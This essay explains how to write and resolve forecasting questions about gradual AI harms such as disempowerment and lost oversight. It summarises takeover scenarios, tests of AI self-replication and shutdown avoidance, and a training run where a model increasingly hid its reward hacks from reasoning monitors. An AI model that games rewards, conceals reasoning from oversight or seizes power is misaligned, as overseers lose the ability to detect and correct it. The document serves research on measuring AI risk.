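# Resolving forecasting questions about gradual and diffuse AI harms

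## Why some AI harms have no date on which they happen

A forecasting question is a question about the future, written so that someone can check the answer later. People give a probability to each possible answer, and a judge later compares their forecasts with what happened. Resolution means settling the question, and no forecast can be scored without it. Metaculus, an online platform that scores thousands of forecasters, runs such questions on science, health, geopolitics and AI.

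Forecasting questions suit events with clear dates, such as the start of a war, the passage of a bill or the launch of a rocket. Some AI dangers would also have a clear date, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that blacked out a continent. But many of the effects that people fear are diffuse harms, which spread over many people and a long time and have no single event to mark them. For example, work could become scarce in one trade after another, officials could sign decisions they no longer understand, readers could lose track of which sources to believe, and ordinary people could lose influence over governments and companies. Forecasting questions about these harms have to be settled some other way, and every way tried so far has drawbacks.

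### The parts of an ordinary question

One Metaculus question was whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021. It resolved No because the rate fell below 5% before then.

A question like this has five parts. The outcome is a rate that stays above 5%. The deadline is the end of November 2021. The source is the publisher of the number, which for American unemployment is the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The resolution criteria are the written rules that tie these together, and they specify which of the several official unemployment rates counts, whether a later revision matters, and what to do if the figure is exactly 5.0%. The fallback covers unexpected problems, such as the publisher shutting down or changing its method.

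Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters agree to the criteria when they take part, and if two careful readers understand them differently, one will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. When a source disappears, Metaculus staff look for an equivalent, unless the question's text forbids it. Some questions can't be resolved and close without an answer or a score, which is annulment in the broad sense. Metaculus labels these questions "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's assumptions have failed.

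The platform's guidance also gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and recommends asking about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The replacement can be resolved, but someone who wanted to know about collapse gets a forecast of one organisation's rating of political rights and civil liberties instead. This substitution illustrates almost all the difficulties of forecasting diffuse harms.

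### What scoring needs

In 1950 a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that his profession had argued for half a century about how to tell a good forecast from a bad one. The score that carries his name is the simplest in common use. For a yes/no question, take the forecast probability p, subtract the outcome x (1 for yes, 0 for no), and square the result:

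(p − x)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Some versions add the squared errors for both answers, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* explains, and this doubles every score.) Suppose one forecaster had given an 80% chance that unemployment would stay above 5% and another had given 30%. The question resolved No, so the first scores 0.8² = 0.64 and the second 0.3² = 0.09. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

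Besides punishing large errors, squaring rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 70% and reports q. The expected score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which simplifies to (q − 0.7)² + 0.21. This is smallest, and therefore best, when q = 0.7, the honest answer. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Without the squaring, the expected error is 0.7 − 0.4q, and the forecaster does best by reporting 100%. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include the general version of both results as exercises. Metaculus bases its scores on a logarithm instead of a square, and its *Scores FAQ* gives the same reason, that the rule rewards honest forecasts.

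These scores depend on x, which the judge decides. Had the judge ruled Yes on the unemployment question, the forecaster at 80% would have scored 0.04 instead of 0.64. This causes little trouble for unemployment, because the judge only has to look up a number. It matters more for a question on whether human oversight of AI has declined. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that it will decline, but thinks a judge would find a real decline proven only half the time and would never find one that wasn't there. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by forecasting 45%. Readers will take that number as doubt that oversight will decline, when most of the doubt is about whether the judge would find the decline proven.

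### Where a diffuse harm breaks the question

The first problem is the deadline, which assumes that the harm either has or hasn't happened by a given day. A firm that stops replacing its translators as they retire never lays anybody off, and no one records the day of its last human translation. The obvious fix is to count the harm as having happened once it reaches a chosen level, but the literature offers few levels to choose from. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, bases her account of slow AI risk on "critical thresholds" and leaves their values to later work. She suggests setting them through risk assessment, historical precedent, and expert consensus, and updating them regularly as society changes. Regular updating is sensible for a regulator, but in forecasting it would change a question's terms while the question is still open.

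The outcome also needs a definition that people share. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but they warn that the interval only gives a direction. It has no calibrated scale or universal threshold, and it doesn't specify how influence is divided among people or which decisions they can still contest. Suppose a hospital board reviews every recommendation of a diagnostic system and approves all of them because no member can follow the reasoning. The board's oversight is either complete or absent, depending on the definition.

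Attribution, or deciding how much of a change AI caused, creates problems for both the resolution source and the criteria. When a company cuts a thousand jobs and mentions AI in the announcement, the real cause may be AI, falling sales, or a bad acquisition two years earlier. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, remarks in a footnote that the true cause matters less for politics than whom the public blames. That may well be right, but it doesn't help a judge who has to rule on the cause. A question about what companies announce would be easy to resolve, but it would measure announcements rather than the job losses AI caused.

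People can also agree on every fact and still dispute whether anything bad took place. If most of a country comes to get its news from an AI assistant's summaries, some people will regret the loss of a shared press and others will say they understand the news better. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry about such changes, but in *Gradual Disempowerment* they concede that a culture in which AI systems make and filter most of what people read and watch is "not obviously bad in and of itself", though it would leave people less able to steer the culture. A question writer can avoid this dispute by asking only whether the change will happen. That's usually wise, but the forecast then gives only the probability of the change, and readers must judge for themselves whether it is a harm.

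The last obstacle is that a harm may be reversed. If a ministry hands its budget decisions to an AI system in 2030 and reclaims them in 2034, a question about whether it has lost power would resolve yes if it closed in 2032 and no if it closed in 2035. This is a serious problem for the gravest claims, which are about permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a civilisation's failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that it never will; proving that would require evidence of why recovery stays out of reach. Likewise, they count lost influence as disempowerment only if there is no realistic way to regain it. Observation at a question's deadline can therefore establish the state of things on that day, but not whether it is permanent.

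### Why anyone expects catastrophe without an event

Several writers argue that slow harms could be as bad as any sudden disaster, which would make them worth forecasting.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. For example, a drop in reported crime is easier to measure than crime prevention, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, which works well for measurable goals. So institutions get much better at hitting their proxies, but only somewhat better at achieving what the proxies stood for. For a while, people notice the problems and patch the proxies. Eventually the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning and has to be done by trial and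 error too, which again optimizes for something measurable.

Christiano calls the result a slow-rolling catastrophe. People really do get richer for a time, and educated people sincerely disagree about whether things are going well. There may never be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure. This is awkward for question writers, because the system has become good at looking prosperous. The second part of Christiano's essay describes a failure that would have a date, in which AI systems that seek influence bring on a sudden breakdown during a war or some other shock.

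Kasirzadeh framed the contrast as two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover) comes from abrupt, large-scale events. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Her example is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, markets crash, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to coordinate a response.

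The accumulative path does end in an event with a date, and a question about the blackout would resolve cleanly. But the more important forecast is how well society could withstand the attack, since a more resilient society might have suffered only a bad month from it. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions. She replies that this complexity is a reason to build monitoring systems, though she admits they would need a lot of development. Her reply shows why measurement would be worth having, but not whether it would work.

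Kulveit and colleagues also describe a harm with no triggering event. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or choosing what to buy, but mostly because the systems need human work and thought to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for more than a century, so whoever runs the economy has to care about people as buyers and workers. States need people as taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, these systems will need people less, and people's deliberate acts will lose force too. They point to "rentier states", which live on oil money and tend to answer less to their citizens, as a partial precedent.

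The decline then spreads from one system to the next, because money buys political influence, which in turn protects money. In the end, people can't command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps can't feed themselves. All of this can happen without anyone intending it if companies and governments just keep choosing the cheaper and faster option.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment is much harder to detect because GDP would be rising, crime might be down, elections would continue, and oversight boards would still meet, though they would control little. The authors propose metrics for lost influence but concede that many of these systems have no external reference point to measure against.

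A line of probability theory shows what is at stake for forecasters. Let E be an existential outcome and C a civilisation-scale catastrophe of the sort that gets a date. Then, as Sienicki and Sienicki write it in slightly different symbols,

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The second term covers permanent disempowerment without a disaster. If all of a forecasting tournament's questions are about dated disasters, its forecasts provide information about only the first term, and leaving out the second amounts to assuming that it is zero.

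### Would people really sit still for it?

Jedlička, at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these scenarios are unlikely to unfold as written. He says Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the social mechanisms by which societies push back. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, strike and vote. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have already struck over AI. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI in incompatible ways, so he thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is improbable. He expects diverging paths, some violent, and adds that fear of advanced AI could itself set off an upheaval that changes what gets built.

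Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag because she allows for local recoveries, and Kulveit's group devote a section to the hope that states, markets and culture will keep one another in check. But the group argue that rescues tend to shift the burden. If the state supports everyone who has lost their job, people depend on the state, and the state no longer depends on their taxes. They also expect AI to make police and armies strong enough to foresee unrest and stop it. Christiano, too, had expected populist pushes for reform, mostly badly aimed, and thought that a state that really slowed down would soon fall behind its rivals. Two years later, in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he added that the changes eventually become impossible to reverse, because almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world by then, including AI systems, don't want them reversed.

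The best reply to Jedlička is that the machine-breakers and strikers in his historical cases lived in economies that could not run without workers, and that even the harshest regimes needed human soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues claim that AI would remove this dependence on people. If they're right, past resistance is weak evidence about future resistance, but Jedlička's history still applies if AI leaves people indispensable in enough places. Nobody can settle this central question yet. Jedlička grants that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

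His critique is strongest against the claim that the process would be global and permanent. It barely weakens the case for measuring the process, and arguably strengthens it, since a process that can change direction is worth watching at the points where it might do so. The critique also gives question writers reason to ask about each country separately, to ask about strikes and new laws as well as decline, and to avoid assuming that a trend will keep its direction.

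Five designs are available for such questions. They differ mainly in where they put the difficulty.

| Design | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Single indicator | One published quantity that moves with the harm | Every part of the harm that the quantity misses |
| Threshold on a trend | A baseline, a level that counts, and a rule for noisy years | The difference between a near miss and no change at all |
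| Index | Several indicators or questions, with stated weights | A plain meaning, since very different worlds can produce the same number |
| Expert panel | Judges who will still be available and trusted years later | Certainty about the rules, since forecasters must also predict the judges |
| Graded outcome | A scale from no to yes, with a description of each degree | A clean verdict, since the dispute moves from "whether" to "how far" |

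## Choosing indicators for disempowerment and lost human oversight

Each of these designs starts with someone deciding what would count as the harm. Nobody has yet produced a generally accepted definition for the loss of human control. Human influence over the future has no official measure comparable to the unemployment rate, so a question about it needs an indicator, a measured quantity that stands in for a harm nobody can observe directly. One serious attempt to write such questions ended with the writers asking a critic for better definitions.

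### A catastrophe that GDP would miss

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran an eight-week exercise with eleven people sceptical of AI risk and eleven specialists who worried about it. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). By the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

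*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defined the outcome as human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant annual world GDP below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, or a human population below one million. Either condition had to begin before 2100 and last continuously for at least a million years.

World GDP in 2022 was roughly $100 trillion, so the economy would have to shrink by about 99%. People do measure GDP and population, but nobody could judge whether the collapse half of the definition had been met, because the collapse would have to last a million years. This was a limited problem for FRI's study, which mainly looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100, but a tournament that had to score the answers would be unworkable with this definition.

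When FRI published the results in March 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in the comments that the definition left out most of what he feared. He thought it covered about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He saw no reason for a takeover to shrink the economy or the population that far. By default he expected enormous economic growth, and expected whoever held power to keep some humans around. He described five futures that he would call existential catastrophes and that FRI's definition would miss:

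- AIs take over by force and kill billions of people, then leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, which is still enough to support a very large population.
- AIs gain control of an AI company, partner with a powerful country and come to run it, and at no point find mass killing worth the trouble.
- AIs obtain legal rights, compete peacefully, respect most property, and end up with nearly all the wealth and power.
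- AIs keep people alive for purposes of their own and subject them to things they never agreed to.
- AIs kill all but a few hundred thousand people, preserve some of them, and later give humanity a moderate share of resources.

The last of these would push the population below FRI's floor, but only after a million years. The peaceful futures would never come near either floor, and GDP would probably be very high. Greenblatt granted that people might disagree about how bad those futures are, since everyone now alive could live a full and comfortable life in them. He counted them as catastrophes because humanity would have lost its long-run potential.

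FRI's team replied that they had first wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, which includes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This covers "unrecoverable dystopia", in which people survive but can't escape terrible conditions. After several rounds of expert interviews, the team still had no satisfying resolution criteria for either phrase. The advisers who were concerned about the danger thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of it, so the team dropped the rest.

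They had also tried a looser test, asking for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100. The concerned median was 32% and the sceptical median 1%, so the two groups remained far apart under the new definition. The concerned group also evidently expected more deaths than Greenblatt did, so his estimate doesn't justify multiplying their 20% by four. But the looser test still depends on deaths, and it would miss the peaceful futures just as the original did.

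The two camps' forecasts were much closer under a much wider definition. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about extinction, a 50% fall in population, or human well-being below 4 out of 10, at any time in the next thousand years. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, whereas their earlier medians had differed by a factor of more than 150. The new question changed the time span as well as the outcome, so we can't tell how much of the convergence came from the definition. Still, anyone who saw only the sceptics' earlier 0.12% would badly misjudge how much harm they expected from AI.

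### Asking about power directly

FRI also asked about control directly. Participants were asked in what year, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

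Greenblatt asked whether the forecasting question would count people who deferred to AI advisers that really represented their interests, people who slowly enhanced themselves until they had become artificial intelligences, or people who carefully chose AI successors and handed over their resources. FRI's team called the question highly imperfect, agreed that it allowed for good kinds of displacement, and said it was ambiguous where humans merge with AI. They had added it because some participants cared more about takeover than about mass death. They still considered the 405-year gap informative because it showed how differently the two groups pictured the future.

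That defence seems right, but it only supports the question as a survey item. As a forecasting question, it has another flaw because it asks when the forecaster will agree with a statement, which gives a judge no outcome to look up. Two people could watch the same events, come to agree with the statement in different decades, and both have forecast perfectly.

Greenblatt suggested asking instead when the gap in ability between AIs and present-day humans would match the gap between humans and field mice, or when civilisation would use more than a hundredth of the sun's yearly energy output. The energy question has the advantage of a physical unit. But both questions are about how powerful AI or civilisation has become, and FRI's team pointed out that they don't measure who is in charge. Greenblatt came closer with another test, which was whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture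 humans if they wanted to. This covers the peaceful takeovers that GDP misses, but it is hypothetical, and the answer could be observed only if AIs tried to do these things. He added that the AIs would also have to be unintended successors, or successors whose appointers would regret choosing them, and he regretted how complex the definition had become.

### What an indicator has to do

The exchange suggests three tests for an indicator. An indicator is valid if it moves when the harm occurs and mostly stays the same otherwise. It is available if someone publishes the number and will probably still publish it at the deadline. FRI's GDP floor does well on availability and badly on validity, while Greenblatt's test of what AIs could do to humans does the opposite. The third test is whether the indicator distinguishes welcome delegation from lost control, since people often hand work to others,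 such as accountants, without losing power.

Even a dramatic indicator is almost worthless if it is about as likely when a country delegates happily to AI as when it loses control to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks these two outcomes equally likely, and that labour's share of national income would fall sharply in 90% of the futures with lost control and 75% of the happy ones. If the fall occurs, the probability of lost control rises from 50% to only about 55%. If the same fall occurred in just 30% of the happy futures, the probability would rise to 75%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which is 1.2 in the first case and 3 in the second.

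Rosenberg and colleagues made a related calculation with real forecasts, estimating how far the answer to each short-term question would shift beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about near-term economic effects did not look strong, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to track danger through economic statistics. The definition of catastrophe may explain part of this, since a slow loss of economic influence has little bearing on extinction or collapse. The same statistics might have been more informative about Greenblatt's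 peaceful takeovers.

### The metrics for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for the slow loss of human influence itself. Some are familiar statistics, but others would require new kinds of records. The verdicts in this table are rough judgements, and specialists may dispute a few of them.

| Metric | Validity | Availability | Delegation or lost control? |
|---|---|---|---|
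| Labour's share of GDP | Moderate, since people also hold influence as owners and voters | Good | Falls in both cases |
| AI's share of GDP | Good for the economy | Poor, because national accounts have no such category | Rises in both cases |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Good | Poor, because firms rarely record who really decided | Depends on whether the board could refuse |
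| AI spending without supervision | Good | Poor | Partly separates them |
| Share of popular content made mainly by AI | Weak to moderate | Samples only | Rises in both cases |
| Number and depth of human–AI relationships | Weak | Surveys | Rises in both cases |
| Complexity of legislation | Weak | Good, since anyone can count words and cross-references | Could rise in both cases |
| AI's role in courts, policy and security | Good | Patchy, and often secret | Rises in both cases |
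| Power of democratic mechanisms to change outcomes | Very good | No agreed measure | Mostly separates them |

Most metrics with good data don't distinguish delegation from lost control, because statistical offices count money, people and documents. Control depends on what would have happened if people had wanted something else, and there is little data on that.

Some new metrics, such as AI's share of GDP, would take a lot of work to produce. National accounts divide income between labour and capital, and they count an AI system's earnings as profit for its owner. Kulveit and colleagues want AI treated as a category separate from both. Someone would then have to decide how much of a bank's profit comes from its fraud-detection model and how much from its staff, brand and buildings. Even a perfectly accurate figure would not show whether people directed the AI, since a pension fund could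 earn most of its income from AI systems that its trustees control completely.

By contrast, a question about the length of laws would be easy to resolve but would provide almost no evidence about disempowerment. The rationale for tracking legislative complexity is that people can't steer laws that are too intricate for them to follow. But a tax code could double in length while every citizen has an AI adviser who explains it accurately, and citizens would then understand their taxes better than they do now. A simple one-page statute could also hand benefit decisions to an AI system.

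Unsupervised spending is a more promising indicator. Suppose a company lets an AI agent make purchases of up to $500 without approval and later raises the limit to $50,000. The amount spent without prior human approval is a definite sum that the company could record. But if auditors later review every purchase and can cancel contracts, the company has kept a good deal of control. Question writers would therefore need to specify whether review after the fact counts as supervision.

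Kulveit and colleagues list the underlying problem of distinguishing useful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research question. They also want measures of how influence passes between systems, for example through AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation. No single row of the table would capture this spread of influence, and combining rows creates other difficulties.

Armed forces face the same problem with higher stakes. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) warn that humans may lose control through steps too small to notice until they have already ceded authority. They say that even the military version of gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal definition. They suggest that once it has one, long-running studies or time-series methods might detect the loss of control early.

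Their example of real oversight is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm and didn't pass on the warning, although procedure required it. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Oversight like his is hard to measure with the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that people reject. On nearly every other day Petrov's rate would have been zero, which would not have distinguished him from an officer who would have obeyed the machine. A falling rate could mean either that the system has improved or that people have stopped checking.

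### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The best measurements so far are of individuals rather than societies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. An automated tool rated the conversations so that the researchers could study patterns while protecting users' privacy. Two of the researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

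The team call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone who loves a local forest asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment fails to express their view and they send it anyway, they are situationally disempowered to some extent, even though they could have written the comment themselves.

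This definition handles delegation better than most of the metrics above. Under it, deferring to an assistant or losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the change distorts what people believe, what they value or how they act. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

The difficulty is that a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did next. So Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. The summary in *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage* gives these rates for severe potential:

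| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Implied number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 | About 1,150 |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 | About 710 |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | About 250 |

Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness. Some users had the AI write romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges and apparently sent them mostly or entirely unchanged. Others asked the AI's permission for everyday decisions. In a few cases the researchers found evidence of actual disempowerment, such as people who regretted sending a message because it hadn't sounded like them.

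These rates are low, but how to interpret them depends on whether the concern is the typical conversation or the total number of severe cases. If the rate halved while the number of conversations tripled, the number of severe cases would rise by 50%. Question writers have to choose between the rate and the total before anyone forecasts.

The trend is harder to use. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations for which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, particularly after May 2025. They say they are unsure of the cause. Users who send feedback aren't a random sample, and the mix of such users may have changed. The series also can't serve as the baseline for the December rates, because it covers a different set of conversations and includes moderate cases. Resolving a question about whether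 the problem is growing would require Anthropic to repeat the December exercise with the same definitions and rating tool, which it might not do.

User satisfaction would be a poor indicator of disempowerment. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average. The Decoder reports that approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's judgements or scripts, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them stayed satisfied. Asking people whether they feel in control would therefore miss some of the most disempowered users.

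### When fewer warnings are bad news

AI companies also have to oversee their own systems, and here the data ought to be better, since they control the logs. But what they publish is often worded too loosely for a forecasting question. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that parts of AI research and development are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". That may be true, but the hospital board that approves everything its diagnostic system recommends also remains involved, so the wording doesn't distinguish effective oversight from routine approval.

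A company could publish firmer numbers, such as the share of research tasks that its agents complete without help. This would measure delegation fairly well if readers knew how staff chose the tasks. If researchers hand over only what they expect an agent to manage, the share can stay level while the work becomes much harder. It would not measure control, because a person may check the agent's work carefully or not at all. The share of training runs that a company monitors is a closer measure of oversight, and a rise from half to all of them would be an improvement. But a company that monitors every run can still miss important problems.

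Google's report contains an unusually clear case of an oversight indicator failing. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can read it for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. Fewer mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning would look like progress.

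Google studied a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

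Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and that the number of hacks grew in line with the features associated with them. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and left 11 unmentioned. By the end there would be 126 hacks, about 80 mentioned and 46 not. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled while the most convenient indicator improved by more than half. A question on whether talk of hacking would fall by 50% would have resolved Yes, and most readers would have taken that as good news.

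In a comparable Google run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. Very few questions about society will have a comparison like that. The result comes from one small run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models, but the mechanism is the one Christiano described. Question writers can guard against it by pairing any count of what people or machines report with a separate check on what they did, which the solutions provided in this case.

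### A draft question about oversight

The same approach can make the override rate a usable indicator. The rate depends on both the quality of the AI's recommendations and the attention of the people reviewing them. If an auditor holds the quality fixed by inserting test cases with known answers, any change in the override rate on those cases comes from the reviewers.

Take hospitals where an AI system recommends treatments and a clinician has to approve each one. An auditor mixes in recommendations for invented patients, some sound and some faulty, and removes them before they can affect anyone's care. The score is

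D = (share of faulty recommendations rejected) − (share of sound recommendations rejected).

A clinician who approves everything scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one who rejects everything scores 1 − 1 = 0. One who rejects 80% of the faulty cases and 10% of the sound ones scores 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. A workable draft might read as follows.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will clinicians' oversight of AI treatment recommendations weaken between 2028 and 2030? |
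| Sample | Twenty named hospitals that use such a system and require a clinician's approval in March 2028. |
| Baseline | The average D across those hospitals in an audit from March to May 2028. The question opens after the auditor publishes this figure. |
| Outcome | Yes if the average D from March to May 2030 is at least 0.10 below the baseline. Otherwise No. |
| Test cases | 400 faulty and 400 sound recommendations in each audit, spread equally across the hospitals and drawn at random from one sealed pool that specialists prepare before the first audit. |
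| Source | The report of a named university team, paid in advance for both audits. The first published version counts. |
| Deadline | 31 December 2030. |
| Fallback | A hospital that no longer requires approval stays in the average with D = 0. One that closes, stops using AI or refuses the audit leaves both averages. If fewer than twelve hospitals remain, or no report appears by the deadline, the question is annulled. |

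If the cases were independent, with 800 in each audit and clinicians at around 0.70, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two audits by about 0.035. Cases from the same hospital aren't fully independent, so the real figure would be somewhat larger, but a fall of 0.10 would still be hard to attribute to chance.

Under the draft's rule, a hospital that abolishes approval scores zero and stays in the average. Dropping these hospitals because they have no clinicians left to test would make the question ignore the largest possible loss of oversight. If three of the twenty hospitals abolished approval and the rest stayed at 0.70, the average would fall to 0.595 and the question would resolve Yes. Some of those hospitals might have had good reasons, perhaps because the system had become more reliable than its reviewers, but the question measures only whether clinicians still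 provide a working check.

No such series exists, so the indicator will be available only if a sponsor pays for two audits. The sealed pool keeps the two audits comparable, but by 2030 AI systems may make kinds of mistakes that no specialist thought of in 2028, and clinicians could do well on the old errors while missing the new ones. The auditor could add a second set of fresh cases in 2030 and publish those results separately, but they couldn't settle the question because they would have no baseline.

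## Setting a threshold on a slow trend: the example of 1.5 °C of warming

The hospital question can be resolved by subtracting one audit result from another. Many slow harms would leave a longer record, with yearly figures that fluctuate around a trend, and the judge would have to decide whether the trend had crossed the threshold or only a single unusual year had. Climate scientists already face this problem. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly 200 countries promised to hold global warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Scientists have thermometers, global records going back to 1850, and physical models they can test against the past, but governments have never adopted an official rule for deciding when the world has passed 1.5 °C.

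### How the usual method works

The usual method comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The treaty measures warming from "pre-industrial levels" but gives no dates, so the IPCC first sets a baseline, the average temperature of 1850–1900, partly because global temperature records begin around then. Before 1850, almost all weather stations on land were in Europe, as shown in *How well can we quantify when 1.5°C of global warming has been exceeded?* (Thorne, Nicklas and colleagues, 2026), a review with nearly 70 authors. The early nineteenth century was also abnormally cold because of volcanic eruptions, according to *1.5ºC and all that* (2025), a post on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists.

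The period 1850–1900 wasn't strictly pre-industrial, because the world had probably warmed by about 0.1 °C since 1750. Thorne and colleagues still recommend it as the baseline, because an earlier one would increase the uncertainty in the warming estimate by more than it would increase the estimate itself.

Scientists then subtract the baseline from each year's global temperature and average the results over 20 years. A single year can be 0.2 °C warmer or cooler than the long-term level because of natural swings such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. These swings largely cancel out over two decades. The crossing date is the middle of the first 20-year period whose average reaches the threshold, because when temperature rises steadily, its average over a period equals the temperature at the midpoint.

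Nobody can calculate the 20-year average until ten years after its midpoint. According to *Approaching 1.5°C* (Betts, Belcher and colleagues, 2023), the world passed 1.0 °C by this method in 2011, but nobody could have confirmed it until 2021. Chris Hewitt of the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather and climate agency, told Scientific American that it wouldn't help policymakers much to hear "Oh, so sorry, this happened five or 10 years ago". The wait is shorter for American recessions, because the committee that dates them usually names the start months later. A forecasting question on whether warming will pass 1.5 °C by the end of 2030 couldn't resolve until 2041, and few tournaments would keep it open that long.

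### Why one warm year isn't enough

Using single years would avoid the wait, but on that rule the world crossed 1.5 °C in 2024 and went back below it in 2025. The WMO put 2024, the first calendar year above the line, at about 1.55 °C, and the figure for 2025 was 1.44 °C. On a single-day rule, the crossing came much earlier, because one widely used dataset has had days above 1.5 °C since late 2015.

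Single years can mislead badly, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the true long-term level is one standard deviation (the typical size of a year's random swing) below the threshold, and the swings follow a bell curve and are independent from year to year. Every Yes is then false because the long-term level is below the threshold, and the wording of the question determines how often a Yes occurs.

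| Rule for resolving Yes | Calculation | Chance of a false Yes |
|---|---|---|
| One named year is above the line | Chance of a swing larger than +1 standard deviation | 16% |
| At least one year in five is above the line | 1 − 0.84⁵ | 58% |
| The five-year average is above the line | Averaging divides the swing by √5, so the line is 2.24 standard deviations away | About 1% |

The middle rule is dangerous because it sounds natural. Noise in any single year can falsely resolve "Will the rate exceed 10% in any year before 2035?" as Yes, and over ten years the chance of a false Yes reaches 82%.

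The 1% figure is too low for real data. Thorne and colleagues warn that yearly swings in temperature are strongly autocorrelated, so a warm year tends to follow a warm year. If half of each year's swing carries over into the next, the five-year average falsely crosses the threshold about 7% of the time. Averaging still helps a lot, but less than it would if the years were independent, because each year adds less new information. Many social statistics probably behave the same way, since a recession or a change of government affects several years in a row.

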